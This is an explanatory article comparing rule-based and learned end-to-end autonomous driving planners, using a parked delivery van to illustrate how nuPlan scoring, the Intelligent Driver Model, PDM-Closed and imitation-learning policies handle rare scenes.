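# Rule-based and end-to-end autonomous driving: how each handles rare scenes, and what each costs

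## What are rule-based and end-to-end driving systems, and what is a corner case?

An autonomous driving system converts readings from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors into steering, acceleration and braking. It must first choose a path for the next few seconds, which consists of a line along the road and a speed at each point on that line. Engineers can write rules that choose the path, train a neural network on recorded driving until it produces paths like those of human drivers, or combine the two. Much of the debate over these approaches concerns scenes that are rare in ordinary driving, such as roadworks, a crash site or a vehicle stopped in the lane.

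### One parked van, two designs

Suppose a delivery driver has left a van in the lane of a two-way street, with the hazard lights flashing and the rear doors open. An automated car comes up behind it.

In a modular stack, the car's software is split into components, each of which passes a defined output to the next. Perception turns camera images and laser returns into a list of objects, representing the van as a box with a position, a heading and a speed of zero. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, for example, that the van will stay still and an oncoming car will keep coming. The planner uses the boxes, the forecasts and a map to select a path, perhaps waiting for the oncoming car to pass before steering around the van. Control converts that path into steering and pedal commands.

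If the car hits the van, engineers can check these outputs to see whether perception missed the van or the planner chose badly. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, list this ease of debugging as a strength of the design. They also list two weaknesses: engineers tune each component to its own target, such as detection accuracy, which may not be what safe driving needs, and early errors compound later. Information also gets lost between modules, as Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*. For example, object records in the driving simulator nuPlan hold a box's position, size, velocity, heading and category, but have no field for hazard lights or open doors. A human driver would conclude from the van's open doors that it isn't about to move, but a planner that receives only the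 box can't distinguish the van from a vehicle queuing at a red light.

An end-to-end policy uses one learned system to turn the same camera images into a path or a steering command. Chen and colleagues define such systems as fully differentiable programs that take raw sensor data and produce a plan or controls. "Differentiable" means that training can trace an error in the final path back through every layer and adjust all of them together. Engineers don't have to specify that a van should be represented as a box. If the human drivers in the training data went round vans with open doors and waited behind vans in a queue, the network may learn to use open doors as a cue, but it is harder for engineers to work out why it did or did not.

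An end-to-end system can still have recognisable parts. UniAD, a camera-based network from 2023, has stages for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but its developers designed them all to improve the final plan. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the choice between "modular" and "end-to-end" matters less than which interfaces should stay fixed for safety checks and debugging.

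### Two distinctions that comparisons often mix

Driving systems differ in whether people wrote the planner's rules or a network learned to plan, and also in whether the whole system consists of separate modules or one jointly trained network. These distinctions are separate because a modular stack can contain a learned planner. Researchers often test such planners on privileged input, meaning map data and the exact positions of road users, taken directly from the simulator or recording. The table gives one example of each main type.

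| Type | Example | Input | How it arrives at a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner | PDM-Closed | Map and exact object positions | Generates candidate paths and scores them by hand-written criteria |
| Learned planner on privileged input | Urban Driver | Map and exact object positions | Network trained to match human paths |
| End-to-end policy | UniAD | Camera images | One network trained as a whole |
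| Hybrid planner | PDM-Hybrid | Map and exact object positions | Rules produce the path; a network corrects its later part |

One cell of the grid is empty because an end-to-end policy is learned by definition. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) present both PDM planners in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. In the hybrid planner shown in the table, the network can alter only the trajectory points more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car follows the rule-based plan in simulation.

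UniAD drives from camera images, while PDM-Closed drives from exact positions. If UniAD does worse at the van, the cause may be its planning, or it may have misjudged the van's position from the images. Comparing the two systems cannot show which, because they differ in both planning and input. Dauner and colleagues state that their own tests assume no localisation errors, map errors or missed detections.

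Both approaches are decades old. In 1988 ALVINN, a simple neural network, produced steering commands from a camera and a laser range finder. In the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race run by the US defence research agency, driverless cars had to follow traffic laws on a 96-kilometre course in a mock town. Rule-based planners of the kind used in that race search for the path that scores best under a formula written by engineers. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards learning-based planning* that this formula needs a lot of manual tuning. NVIDIA revived the camera-to-steering idea in 2016 with PilotNet, which learned by imitating human drivers. ChauffeurNet (2019) applied learning to the planner itself, using a drawn overhead view of the scene as input.

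By then, learning had become the standard approach to perception and prediction, but not to planning. In 2023, a mostly rule-based entry won the first public planning contest on nuPlan, run by Karnchanachari and colleagues. Research has since moved towards networks like UniAD and, more recently, towards vision-language-action models, which start from a model pretrained on images and text.

### The long tail and its corner cases

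Most minutes of driving are alike. The long tail is the very large number of other scene types, each rare, that together occur often enough to matter. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), the driverless-taxi company Waymo released 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours in total, of situations that occur with a frequency below 0.03 percent.

A corner case is one scene from that tail. Researchers first classified corner cases by what is unusual in the sensor data. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) ranks them by how hard they are to detect. From easiest to hardest, the levels are odd pixels, changed surroundings, unknown objects, unusual arrangements of objects, and events that unfold over several images. The examples in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) include dirt on the lens, a move from European to American roads, an animal, people pictured on a billboard, and a car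 accident.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, argue that such lists ignore a given system's training data. For example, one earlier scheme treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, yet the BMW and Daimler systems that drive without constant supervision operate only in jams. Schmidt et al. instead propose that an observation x with label y is a corner case when P(x, y) ≈ 0 under the training data. An unknown object in familiar surroundings counts, and so does a familiar street in fog if the training data had no fog. A scene therefore stops being a corner case once engineers add enough examples of it to the training data.

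That definition suits a perception network, which Schmidt and colleagues had in mind. It does not apply to a rule-based planner, which has no training set and fails when none of its candidate paths is acceptable. The same van can be routine for one system and cause another to fail. How rarely a scene occurs on the road is a cruder criterion, but it applies to both kinds of system.

Rare scenes are also hard for different reasons. The van scene is hard mostly because of its geometry. Every object is ordinary, but the car needs to find room to pass, either within its own lane or by crossing into the oncoming lane and returning. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, test both manoeuvres in interPlan, a set of 80 scenes they made by altering nuPlan recordings.

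A crash site is also hard to interpret. Two collided cars have overlapping boxes, which rarely if ever appear in driving data, and the planner has to treat them as vehicles that will not move off again. It also has to treat a row of cones as closing a lane, although each cone is a small obstacle with a gap beside it. nuPlan's records represent a police officer waving traffic through as a pedestrian with a position and a velocity, and omit the gesture, which is the information that matters most.

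Other corner cases are failures of perception, where the system has no category for an object, such as an unfamiliar animal or a load that has fallen off a lorry. If perception outputs no bounding box for the object, even a faultless planner may drive into it. An end-to-end policy needs no category, but its training data may contain no examples that link similar images with braking. Tests on privileged input remove this problem because the simulator supplies every box.

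### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives the planner a recorded situation and measures how far its path is from the one the human driver took, without moving the car along the planner's path. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the planner's path, so each choice changes the situation that follows.

If the human driver in the recording waited four seconds behind the van although the road was clear, a planner that safely pulls out at once gets a large open-loop error. Small mistakes add little to the open-loop error, because the test resets the car to the human's track at every step. In closed loop, they accumulate and may take the car somewhere that no training example covers. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and recovery as things an open-loop test cannot measure.

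Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Karnchanachari and colleagues compared Urban Driver with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that follows the lane's centre line and sets the speed by the gap to the vehicle ahead. On a scale from 0 to 1, Urban Driver scored 0.90 in open loop and IDM 0.30. In closed loop, with the other traffic replayed from the recording, IDM led by 0.73 to 0.68. Its lead was larger when the other cars could react, 0.76 to 0.67, but Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that this test may favour IDM because those cars also run on it. That bias can't explain IDM's lead with replayed traffic, because the replayed cars don't run on IDM.

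Dauner and colleagues also tested PDM-Open, a small network whose only inputs are the car's own recent motion and the centre line of its route. It had the best open-loop score of all the planners they tested, 86 out of 100, even though it receives no information about other road users. In closed loop with replayed traffic, it scored 50.

Better open-loop measures predict closed-loop results more closely. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for systems that had taken both kinds of test in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Across seven systems, distance from the human path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop score, which is indistinguishable from chance in so small a sample. Across eight systems, a NAVSIM benchmark score that counts collisions, road departures and progress had a correlation of 0.90. However, a system called SafeDrive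 ranked third on the NAVSIM score and fifth in the closed-loop test. It had the best collision figures of the eight but drove cautiously, and the closed-loop test deducts points for slowness. Eight systems are a small sample, but the results suggest that much of the problem comes from treating one human's path as the right answer.

### How nuPlan scores a scene

nuPlan combines a simulator with 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A scene lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives the past two seconds of observations and returns a path for the next eight, and a fixed controller moves the car along it. The closed-loop score, in the normalised form that Dauner and colleagues give in their *Supplementary Material* (2023), is

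scene score = (product of multipliers) × (5 × collision margin + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Progress is the distance the car covered as a share of the distance the human driver covered. The collision margin is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.95 seconds from a collision at current speeds and headings, and 0 otherwise. Comfort is 1 if acceleration, turning and jerk all stay within limits, and 0 otherwise.

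The multipliers lower the score for serious failures. An at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist sets the score for the whole scene to zero, as does leaving the drivable area or making less than 20 percent of the human driver's progress. Hitting a single cone halves the score. Driving against the traffic direction halves it if the car travels more than 2 metres within a second, and sets it to zero if the car travels more than 6 metres in that time.

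In the van example, the human driver has now passed the van and covered 75 metres. The figures are invented, and each car stays within all limits not listed in its row.

| What the car does | Multiplier | Weighted average | Scene score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops smoothly behind the van after 30 metres and stays there | 1 | (5 + 5 × 0.4 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Passes in the oncoming lane at 5 metres per second, covering 75 metres | 0.5 | 16 / 16 = 1 | 0.50 |
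| Pulls out too late and hits the van | 0 | Makes no difference | 0 |

The car that never passes the van scores highest. At 7 metres per second, about 25 kilometres per hour, the successful overtake would have scored zero, the same as the crash. These rules are sensible for everyday lane-following, which Hallgarten and colleagues observe makes up most of nuPlan. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes and still scores above 90 out of 100. For interPlan, they changed the rules so that a car stuck behind an obstacle scores zero, and using the oncoming lane carries no penalty in overtakes and at crash sites. Under those rules, the waiting car's score falls from 0.81 to 0, and the overtaking car's rises from 0.50 to 1.

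## How does a rule-based planner drive, and why does it stop behind a parked van?

The planner PDM-Closed scores above 90 on nuPlan even though it cannot change lanes. It builds its candidate paths with an older, simpler rule, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). IDM controls only speed. In nuPlan's version, a map search finds a sequence of lanes to the destination, the car follows their centre line, and one formula sets its acceleration at every moment.

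Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) introduced the formula in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, a study of traffic jams on German motorways. They wanted to simulate the jams that form near lane closures, slip roads and hills, and they modelled only a single lane because lane changes did not matter for that purpose. A driver in a jam should keep a safe gap and wait for the vehicle ahead to move.

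### The Intelligent Driver Model

The formula has two lines. The first gives the acceleration, and the second gives the gap the car should keep, s*, which the first line needs:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2 × √(a × b))

The settings in the table are nuPlan's, as Dauner and colleagues list them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Setting in nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
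| v | The car's current speed | Measured |
| s | Gap to the vehicle ahead, bumper to bumper | Measured |
| Δv | Closing speed: the car's speed minus that of the vehicle ahead | Measured |
| v₀ | Desired speed | The speed limit, or 10 m/s if the map has none |
| s₀ | Gap to keep when stationary | 1 m |
| T | Time gap to keep when moving | 1.5 s |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 3 m/s² |
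| δ | How late the car eases off as it nears v₀ | 4 |

The 1 in the brackets stands for full acceleration, and the formula subtracts two terms from it. The first, (v / v₀)^δ, rises to 1 as the car reaches its desired speed, so on an empty road the car stops accelerating at the speed limit. The second, (s* / s)², grows as the actual gap shrinks relative to the desired gap. The desired gap is small when the car follows another at the same speed, because Δv is then zero, and large when it approaches something stationary.

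Under the formula, a car also brakes more sharply as a situation becomes more urgent. To stop from speed v within a distance s, a car needs a steady deceleration of at least v² / (2s). Treiber and colleagues show that at high closing speeds, a car using IDM brakes at roughly that deceleration squared, divided by b. With b at 3 m/s², a car that needs 1.5 m/s² brakes at only 0.75 m/s² at first, while a car that needs 4 m/s² brakes at about 5.3 m/s². In both cases the braking then moves towards 3 m/s².

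### Approaching the van

Suppose the car is driving at a speed limit of 10 m/s (36 km/h) when the delivery van is 60 metres ahead. The van is stationary, so the closing speed equals the car's own speed. The desired gap is 1 + 15 + 100 / 3.46 = 45 metres, and the acceleration is 1 − 1 − (45 / 60)², or about −0.6 m/s². Applying the formula repeatedly from there gives these approximate figures:

| Gap to the van (m) | Speed (m/s) | Desired gap (m) | Acceleration (m/s²) |
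|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.0 | 45 | −0.6 |
| 30 | 8.3 | 33 | −0.7 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 22 | −1.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 8 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The car stops smoothly and safely. In the last row its speed is zero, so the desired gap is s₀, one metre, which is also the actual gap. The acceleration is 1 − 0 − (1 / 1)² = 0, so the car stays where it is. If it had stopped two metres from the van, the formula would give 1 − (1 / 2)² = 0.75 m/s², and the car would creep forward until the gap was one metre.

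The formula has no term for how long the car has waited or for free space beside the van, so after an hour the result is still zero. nuPlan's IDM planner also handles a red light as a stationary obstacle, which it places at the junction. That works because the obstacle disappears when the light turns green. The van produces the same numbers as the red light, but it may stay there until the driver finishes work.

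### How PDM-Closed chooses among 15 candidates

PDM-Closed, a planner from Dauner and colleagues, keeps IDM's speed rule. It generates several versions of the IDM plan, simulates each for a few seconds, and picks the best.

The planner first searches the map for the shortest sequence of lanes along the route and extracts their centre line. It then forecasts where other road users will go by assuming that each will keep its present speed and heading. To limit computation, it considers only the nearest 50 vehicles, 25 pedestrians, 10 bicycles and 50 static objects.

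The planner makes 15 candidates by running IDM for four seconds along each of three lines at each of five target speeds. The lines are the centre line and copies shifted one metre to the left and right. The target speeds are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the speed limit. Dauner and colleagues raised the maximum acceleration to 1.5 m/s² and δ to 10 so that the car would make more progress. At 90 percent of the speed limit on an empty road, those settings give an acceleration of 0.98 m/s², compared with 0.34 m/s² under nuPlan's own settings.

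A car does not follow a planned line exactly. PDM-Closed therefore runs each candidate through a fast copy of nuPlan's controller and vehicle model, and scores the motion that results. Dauner and colleagues describe a score with three multipliers and three weighted terms, which amounts to:

score = collision × drivable area × direction × (5 × progress + 5 × collision margin + 2 × comfort) / 12

The terms mean the same as in nuPlan's own score, except that progress is relative to the candidate that gets furthest without colliding, leaving the road or driving against traffic. Dividing by 12 only puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula above follows the supplement by the planner's developers. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly different version, with minimum progress as a multiplier, direction as a weighted term and an extra term for the speed limit.

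The planner chooses the candidate with the highest score and extends it to the eight seconds that nuPlan requires. If even that candidate would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner outputs an emergency stop instead. The car follows the plan for a fraction of a second, and then the planner repeats the procedure.

### Which obstacles it can pass

In one example, a car two metres wide is driving at 10 m/s in a lane four metres wide, with the van 30 metres ahead. If the van stands half on the pavement and leaves the left half of the lane free, the candidate shifted one metre to the left just fits. It covers 40 metres in four seconds and scores 1. The candidate on the centre line brakes behind the van after about 25 metres, so its progress is 25 / 40 and its score is about 0.84. PDM-Closed goes round the van because the shifted candidate scores higher.

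If the van is in the middle of the lane instead, the car would have to shift by at least two metres to pass it, with half its width in the oncoming lane. None of the three lines goes that far, so every candidate brakes. The one that gets furthest still covers about 25 metres. The planner compares its candidates only with each other, so this one is now the standard for progress. It scores 25 / 25 on that term and a perfect 1 overall, even though it stops behind the van.

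*AGENTS-LLM* (2025), which uses a language model to generate difficult test scenes, has PDM-Closed as its test driver and describes the same outcome. When every candidate breaks a rule, the planner brakes and stays stopped. The paper modifies the planner to allow larger shifts from the centre line and describes this as crucial for lanes blocked by a parked vehicle.

PDM-Closed would wait behind a van that blocks the whole lane even if its candidates included an overtaking path, because overtaking would score lower than waiting. The scoring function includes nuPlan's penalty for driving against traffic, so an otherwise perfect overtake at 5 m/s scores 0.5. A candidate that stays still loses only the progress term and scores (5 + 2) / 12, or 0.58.

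The planner also doesn't look for another route. Ghosh and colleagues point out that it scores 15 new candidates at each step, but bases all of them on lines that it fixed at the first step of the scene. A comment at that point in the published code marks further conditions for replanning as work still to do. Repeating the search would probably return the same lane anyway, because the search weighs lanes by length and a parked van does not make a lane longer. RAD, a later rule-based planner by Ghosh and colleagues, adds the neighbouring lanes and relaxes the penalties when the way is blocked.

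### Why pedestrians who step out are a problem

PDM-Closed assumes that road users will keep doing what they are doing. It forecasts that a person standing at a bus stop will stay there, and it has no rule for slowing down in case they step into the road. If they do, the outcome depends on how far ahead the planner looks.

Hallgarten and colleagues found that plain IDM scored 66 and PDM-Closed scored 48 in their scenes with jaywalkers, even though PDM-Closed itself uses IDM. They attribute this to PDM-Closed looking only two seconds ahead. In two scenes, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that range.

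The arithmetic supports this for faster roads. A car travelling at v m/s and braking at 3 m/s² needs v² / 6 metres to stop, and without braking it covers 2v metres in two seconds. The two distances are equal at 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. At 50 km/h the car needs 32 metres to stop, but a pedestrian two seconds away is 28 metres ahead. Harder braking raises the speed at which the distances are equal, though not indefinitely.

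However, the two-second figure does not match the planner's documentation, which gives four seconds for the simulated candidates and two seconds only for the emergency stop. Hallgarten is an author of both papers, and neither explains the difference. With four seconds, the same braking would be enough up to 24 m/s, so the explanation depends heavily on the length of the look-ahead. In both accounts, the emergency stop, the planner's last defence, begins only when a collision is two seconds away.

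In another of these scenes, PDM-Closed swerved around the pedestrians at high speed when it should have stopped to let them cross. It can do this because it can shift sideways, as it does to pass a badly parked van. The scoring function favours the swerve because a candidate that just misses the pedestrians' forecast positions gets the full score for progress, while one that stops loses some. IDM cannot leave the centre line, so it cannot swerve around them.

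### Results on ordinary scenes

In 2023, Dauner and colleagues tested their planner, PDM-Closed, on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes covering the 14 scene types in that year's contest. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 and IDM scored 77. In a table Hallgarten and colleagues published a year later, which includes some newer systems, the five learned planners scored between 50 and 75 on the same scenes.

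Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues also ran the human drivers' recorded paths through the simulator for *Predictive Driver Model*, their report on the contest entry. With replayed traffic, the human paths scored 94 and PDM-Closed scored 93, so there was little left to gain. The human paths lost points partly because nuPlan's controller sometimes drifts off the path it receives. PDM-Closed accounts for this error in advance by simulating the controller.

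The scores for PDM-Hybrid, which drives identically in closed loop, show where the planner lost points. It caused a collision in about 2 percent of scenes. Some of these collisions happened because the recording vehicle had only just detected an object, which then appeared directly in front of the car. It scored lowest on progress, at 90 to 92. The human drivers often exceeded the speed limit, so a planner that obeys the limit cannot match their progress.

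The contest was closer than the Val14 figures suggest. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won with an overall score of 0.895. The runner-up, a learned planner with an optimiser that corrected its paths, scored 0.875, according to Karnchanachari and colleagues. The overall score averages the two closed-loop tests with an open-loop test, in which learned planners do well. The top four entries all combined learning with hand-written parts.

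PDM-Closed led purely learned planners for about two years. *CaRL* (2025) describes a planner trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error in simulation for a reward. The planner scored 93.9 with replayed traffic and 93.1 with reactive traffic, and was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both. Planners that learn by imitating human drivers still trail PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. Ghosh and colleagues list five that scored 77 to 83, against 92 for PDM-Closed.

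### The overlap with the benchmark's score

PDM-Closed selects its path with a formula very similar to the one nuPlan uses to grade it.

| Term | nuPlan's score | PDM-Closed's own score |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | Multiplier | Multiplier |
| Leaving the drivable area | Multiplier | Multiplier |
| Driving against traffic | Multiplier | Multiplier |
| Less than 20 percent of the human's progress | Multiplier | Left out |
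| Progress | Weight 5, relative to the human driver | Weight 5, relative to the best candidate |
| Collision margin | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
| Speed limit | Weight 4 | Left out |
| Comfort | Weight 2 | Weight 2 |

Dauner and colleagues write that their scoring function "closely resembles" nuPlan's metrics, and their supplement explains why it omits two of them. The candidates already obey the speed limit, so a speed-limit term would not help choose between them. The minimum-progress term depends on how far the human driver went, which a planner cannot know while driving.

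Other researchers discount the result because of the overlap. *MDG* (2025), a paper on a learned traffic model, marks PDM-Closed with an asterisk in its results table to show that it uses prior knowledge of the scoring rules. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) also notes the overlap, although it argues for hand-written planners.

The planner matches the benchmark in more than the formula, since it also has a copy of the simulator's controller and vehicle model. The contest entry also checked whether it was in an open-loop or a closed-loop test, by comparing the car's position with where its last plan should have taken it, and skipped the rule-based part in open loop. Dauner and colleagues added this check to stay within the contest's limit of one second per step, and removed it from the final version.

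The comparison favours PDM-Closed, because a learned planner trained only to copy human paths has never received the grading rules. Still, PDM-Closed is not cheating, since it scores its candidates against its own forecasts, without access to what other road users will actually do, and any planner should consider collisions and comfort.

IDM gives some idea of how much this overlap matters, because it has no scoring function. In 2023 it scored 77, more than any learned planner in the comparison, so the overlap cannot explain why rules were ahead then. It may explain part of the 15-point gap between IDM and PDM-Closed. When Dauner and colleagues altered or removed individual parts of PDM-Closed, it still scored 86 to 89, so no one part accounts for the whole gain.

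That defence has since weakened. *MDG* lists scores with replayed traffic of 89.9 for Diffusion Planner, which learned from human driving, 75.6 for IDM and 92.8 for PDM-Closed. The learned planner now clearly beats IDM, the rule without a scoring function. It trails PDM-Closed by about three points, a gap small enough that PDM-Closed's use of the grading rules could explain all of it.

With reactive traffic, the deficit is about nine points, but PDM-Closed may benefit there, as IDM does, because the surrounding cars run on IDM. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced those cars with learned ones that behave more like human drivers, and the rule-based planners and PDM-Hybrid scored lower. Its developers conclude that rule-based planners may have benefited from the simplified traffic.

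Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, based the NAVSIM score on PDM-Closed's scoring function. Researchers now use this score to grade end-to-end policies that drive from camera images. The NAVSIM score keeps the weights of 5, 5 and 2. It measures progress against the furthest that PDM-Closed's own candidates could safely go, and caps the result at 1, so an end-to-end policy that safely passes a van where PDM-Closed would have stopped gets no extra credit for the added distance.

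## How does a learned driving policy work, and why does it fail in rare scenes?

An engineer can read PDM-Closed's code to find out why it stops behind the van, but a learned policy has no hand-written driving rules to inspect. Its behaviour at the van depends on the driving in its training data, the quantity that training minimised, and how far its own driving has taken it from the situations in that data.

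### Learning by imitation

Most learned policies copy human drivers, which researchers call imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each training example pairs what the car's sensors recorded at one moment, x, with the path the human driver took over the next few seconds, y. Nobody has to label the path by hand, because the recording already contains where the car went next. For the van, x might be the camera images from 30 metres away, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "straight on", and y the curve around the van.

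Training adjusts the network π to minimise its average error over all N pairs:

loss = (1 / N) × Σ distance(π(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The formula has no term for collisions, lanes or traffic law. The policy keeps clear of vans only to the extent that human drivers did and the network has learned which image features correlated with their steering.

### Waypoints and candidate paths

Many policies directly predict waypoints, which are the car's future positions. UniAD, for example, outputs six waypoints, half a second apart. This works well when human drivers all do about the same thing. But if a van is stopped in the middle of a wide one-way street, half the drivers in the data might pass it three metres to the left and half three metres to the right. The single path with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the two, which runs into the van.

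Other policies choose from a fixed list of candidate paths. The network scores each path and outputs the one with the highest score, so it can't return an average of two good paths unless that average is on the list and scores well. PDM-Closed also scores candidates, but it considers far fewer and uses a hand-written scoring function.

Yao, Li and colleagues, in *DriveSuprim*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, describe a policy of this second type. It gets from camera images to a path in five steps:

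1. An image encoder converts the views from three cameras (front-left, front and front-right) into numerical features.
2. A small network does the same for each of 8,192 candidate paths.
3. A decoder combines each path's features with the parts of the images that bear on it. It then estimates how close the path is to what a human would drive, and whether it would avoid collisions, stay on the road, make progress and be comfortable.
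4. The system keeps the 256 candidates with the best scores, and a second decoder scores them again.
5. The path with the highest final score becomes the output.

The training loss has an imitation term and, for each candidate path and each criterion, a term −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)], where s is the network's estimate and y is the correct value. For a safety estimate of 0.9, this term is 2.3 if the path would cause a collision (y = 0) and 0.1 if the path is safe (y = 1).

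The training labels for this end-to-end policy come from NAVSIM's scoring rules, so the policy learns from rules that engineers wrote. When it drives, it has no list of exact positions, so it must estimate from the images whether a path would satisfy those rules.

A selection-based driving policy has more trouble choosing the best path than including a good one among its candidates. Yao and colleagues report that the top-ranked path of one such policy scored 91.9 on average on NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. Always picking the best of the policy's top 256 paths would have scored 98.7, but that requires knowing the paths' scores in advance.

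### How small errors compound

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on situations that human drivers got into, but once the policy drives, its own actions affect what it sees next. If it drifts half a metre towards the van, the next images may show a view that is in none of the human recordings, and the policy's next output is then likely to be worse.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as:

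J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T² × ε

J is the total penalty over a drive of T steps, where each step's penalty is between 0 and 1. π is the learned policy, π* is the human driver, and ε is the average probability that the policy picks a different action from the human in situations the human reaches.

A policy that makes ten decisions per second takes 80 steps in eight seconds. Suppose its average error rate is one in a thousand. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected number of bad steps would be 80 × 0.001 = 0.08. If mistakes can also spoil later steps, the expected number can be as high as 80² × 0.001 = 6.4. The policy reaches this limit if it makes all its mistakes at the first step and never recovers. It then has an 80 × 0.001 = 8 percent chance of a mistake at that step, and each mistake ruins all 80 steps.

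The third column below shows a milder case, in which the chance of a first mistake is the same at every step and the car never recovers from it.

| Error rate per step | Bad steps if each mistake costs one step | Bad steps if the car never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 25 | 64 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 41 | 80 |

In the last row the formula gives 128, but a drive of 80 steps can't have more than 80 bad ones. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the limit as the smaller of the formula's result and the number of steps. Doubling the drive to 160 steps quadruples the 6.4 to 25.6.

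The same paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth without further assumptions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the growth is only linear in the length of the drive if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, training uses a logarithmic loss, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Driving networks meet the first condition, but human drivers do not meet the last, since some pass the van and others wait. Foster and colleagues find that with such experts, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

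In DAgger, the remedy Ross and colleagues proposed, the policy drives, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the policy is retrained with those answers added to the data. If the policy errs at rate ε in the situations its own driving leads to, and an expert taking over after a mistake would lose at most u steps, the limit falls to u × T × ε. With u at 5, the 80-step drive has at most 0.4 extra bad steps. An expert could recover this quickly from a half-metre drift on an open road, but not from hitting the van.

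*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found compounding errors in ordinary turns at junctions. Four end-to-end models planned 86 to 95 percent of turns successfully on NAVSIM, where every plan starts at or near a recorded position. In closed-loop simulators built from real recordings, they completed 9 to 68 percent, even under a more lenient rule. One model's plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2 to 3 percent of frames when the car was on that path, and in 12 percent when the model drove the car.

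Gao and colleagues also rotated the car by four degrees as it entered a junction. Each of the three models they tested was sensitive to rotation in one direction, and rotating the car that way made them fail 22 of 88 turns that they otherwise completed. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres made them fail one run in 176. The scene was ordinary, so the unfamiliar part was probably the car's slightly wrong heading inside the junction.

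They then applied DAgger to a lane-keeping model that completed 19 percent of turns in one simulator. Training on recorded drives raised this to 51 percent, and the closed-loop stage raised it to 76 percent. When they left out examples from the model's own driving, the final figure was 67 percent, so those examples account for only 9 of the 25 points gained in the closed-loop stage.

### Driving by inertia

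In ordinary driving, a car's current motion is a good guide to its path over the next three seconds. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu et al., 2024) calculated that 73.9 percent of nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, consists of driving straight ahead. A network that receives the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate, together called ego status, can use them as what researchers call a shortcut, reaching a low loss on such data without learning much from the images.

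Li and colleagues trained a small network on only the navigation command and ego status (data on the car's own motion, such as its speed). Its average path error was 0.35 metres, against 0.37 for VAD, an end-to-end policy that also uses cameras. When they gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its path error rose only to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reading while leaving the images intact raised the error to 3.19 metres.

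The blank-image test is stronger evidence than the false-speed test, because a false speed would mislead any planner. IDM, for example, would plan to pull away from a standstill if given a speed of zero. The images did help VAD somewhat, since removing them raised the share of its plans that crossed a kerb or other road edge from 2.5 to 3.7 percent.

When its speed reading was zero, VAD planned to stay almost stationary. A car stopped behind the van really does have a speed of zero, so a policy that relies on this shortcut may stay there as IDM does, even though the policy has no rule that makes it wait.

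*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, also from AAAI 2026) calls the habit "drive by inertia" and attributes it to the network's design as well as the data. Many networks mix ego status into the camera features early, which gives the planner easy access to it. The paper's model, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that interprets the scene without ego status in its image features and another that uses it. A later stage combines the two.

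AdaptiveAD is more accurate than VAD, but the evidence that it relies less on its speed reading is mixed. A reading of zero raised VAD's path error from 0.61 to 5.54 metres and AdaptiveAD's from 0.47 to 4.08, about a ninefold increase for both. With an unrealistic reading of 100 metres per second, AdaptiveAD's error was much smaller, at 5.06 metres against VAD's 14.93. In a closed-loop test with a reading of zero, AdaptiveAD kept 40 percent of its normal driving score and VAD kept 33 percent.

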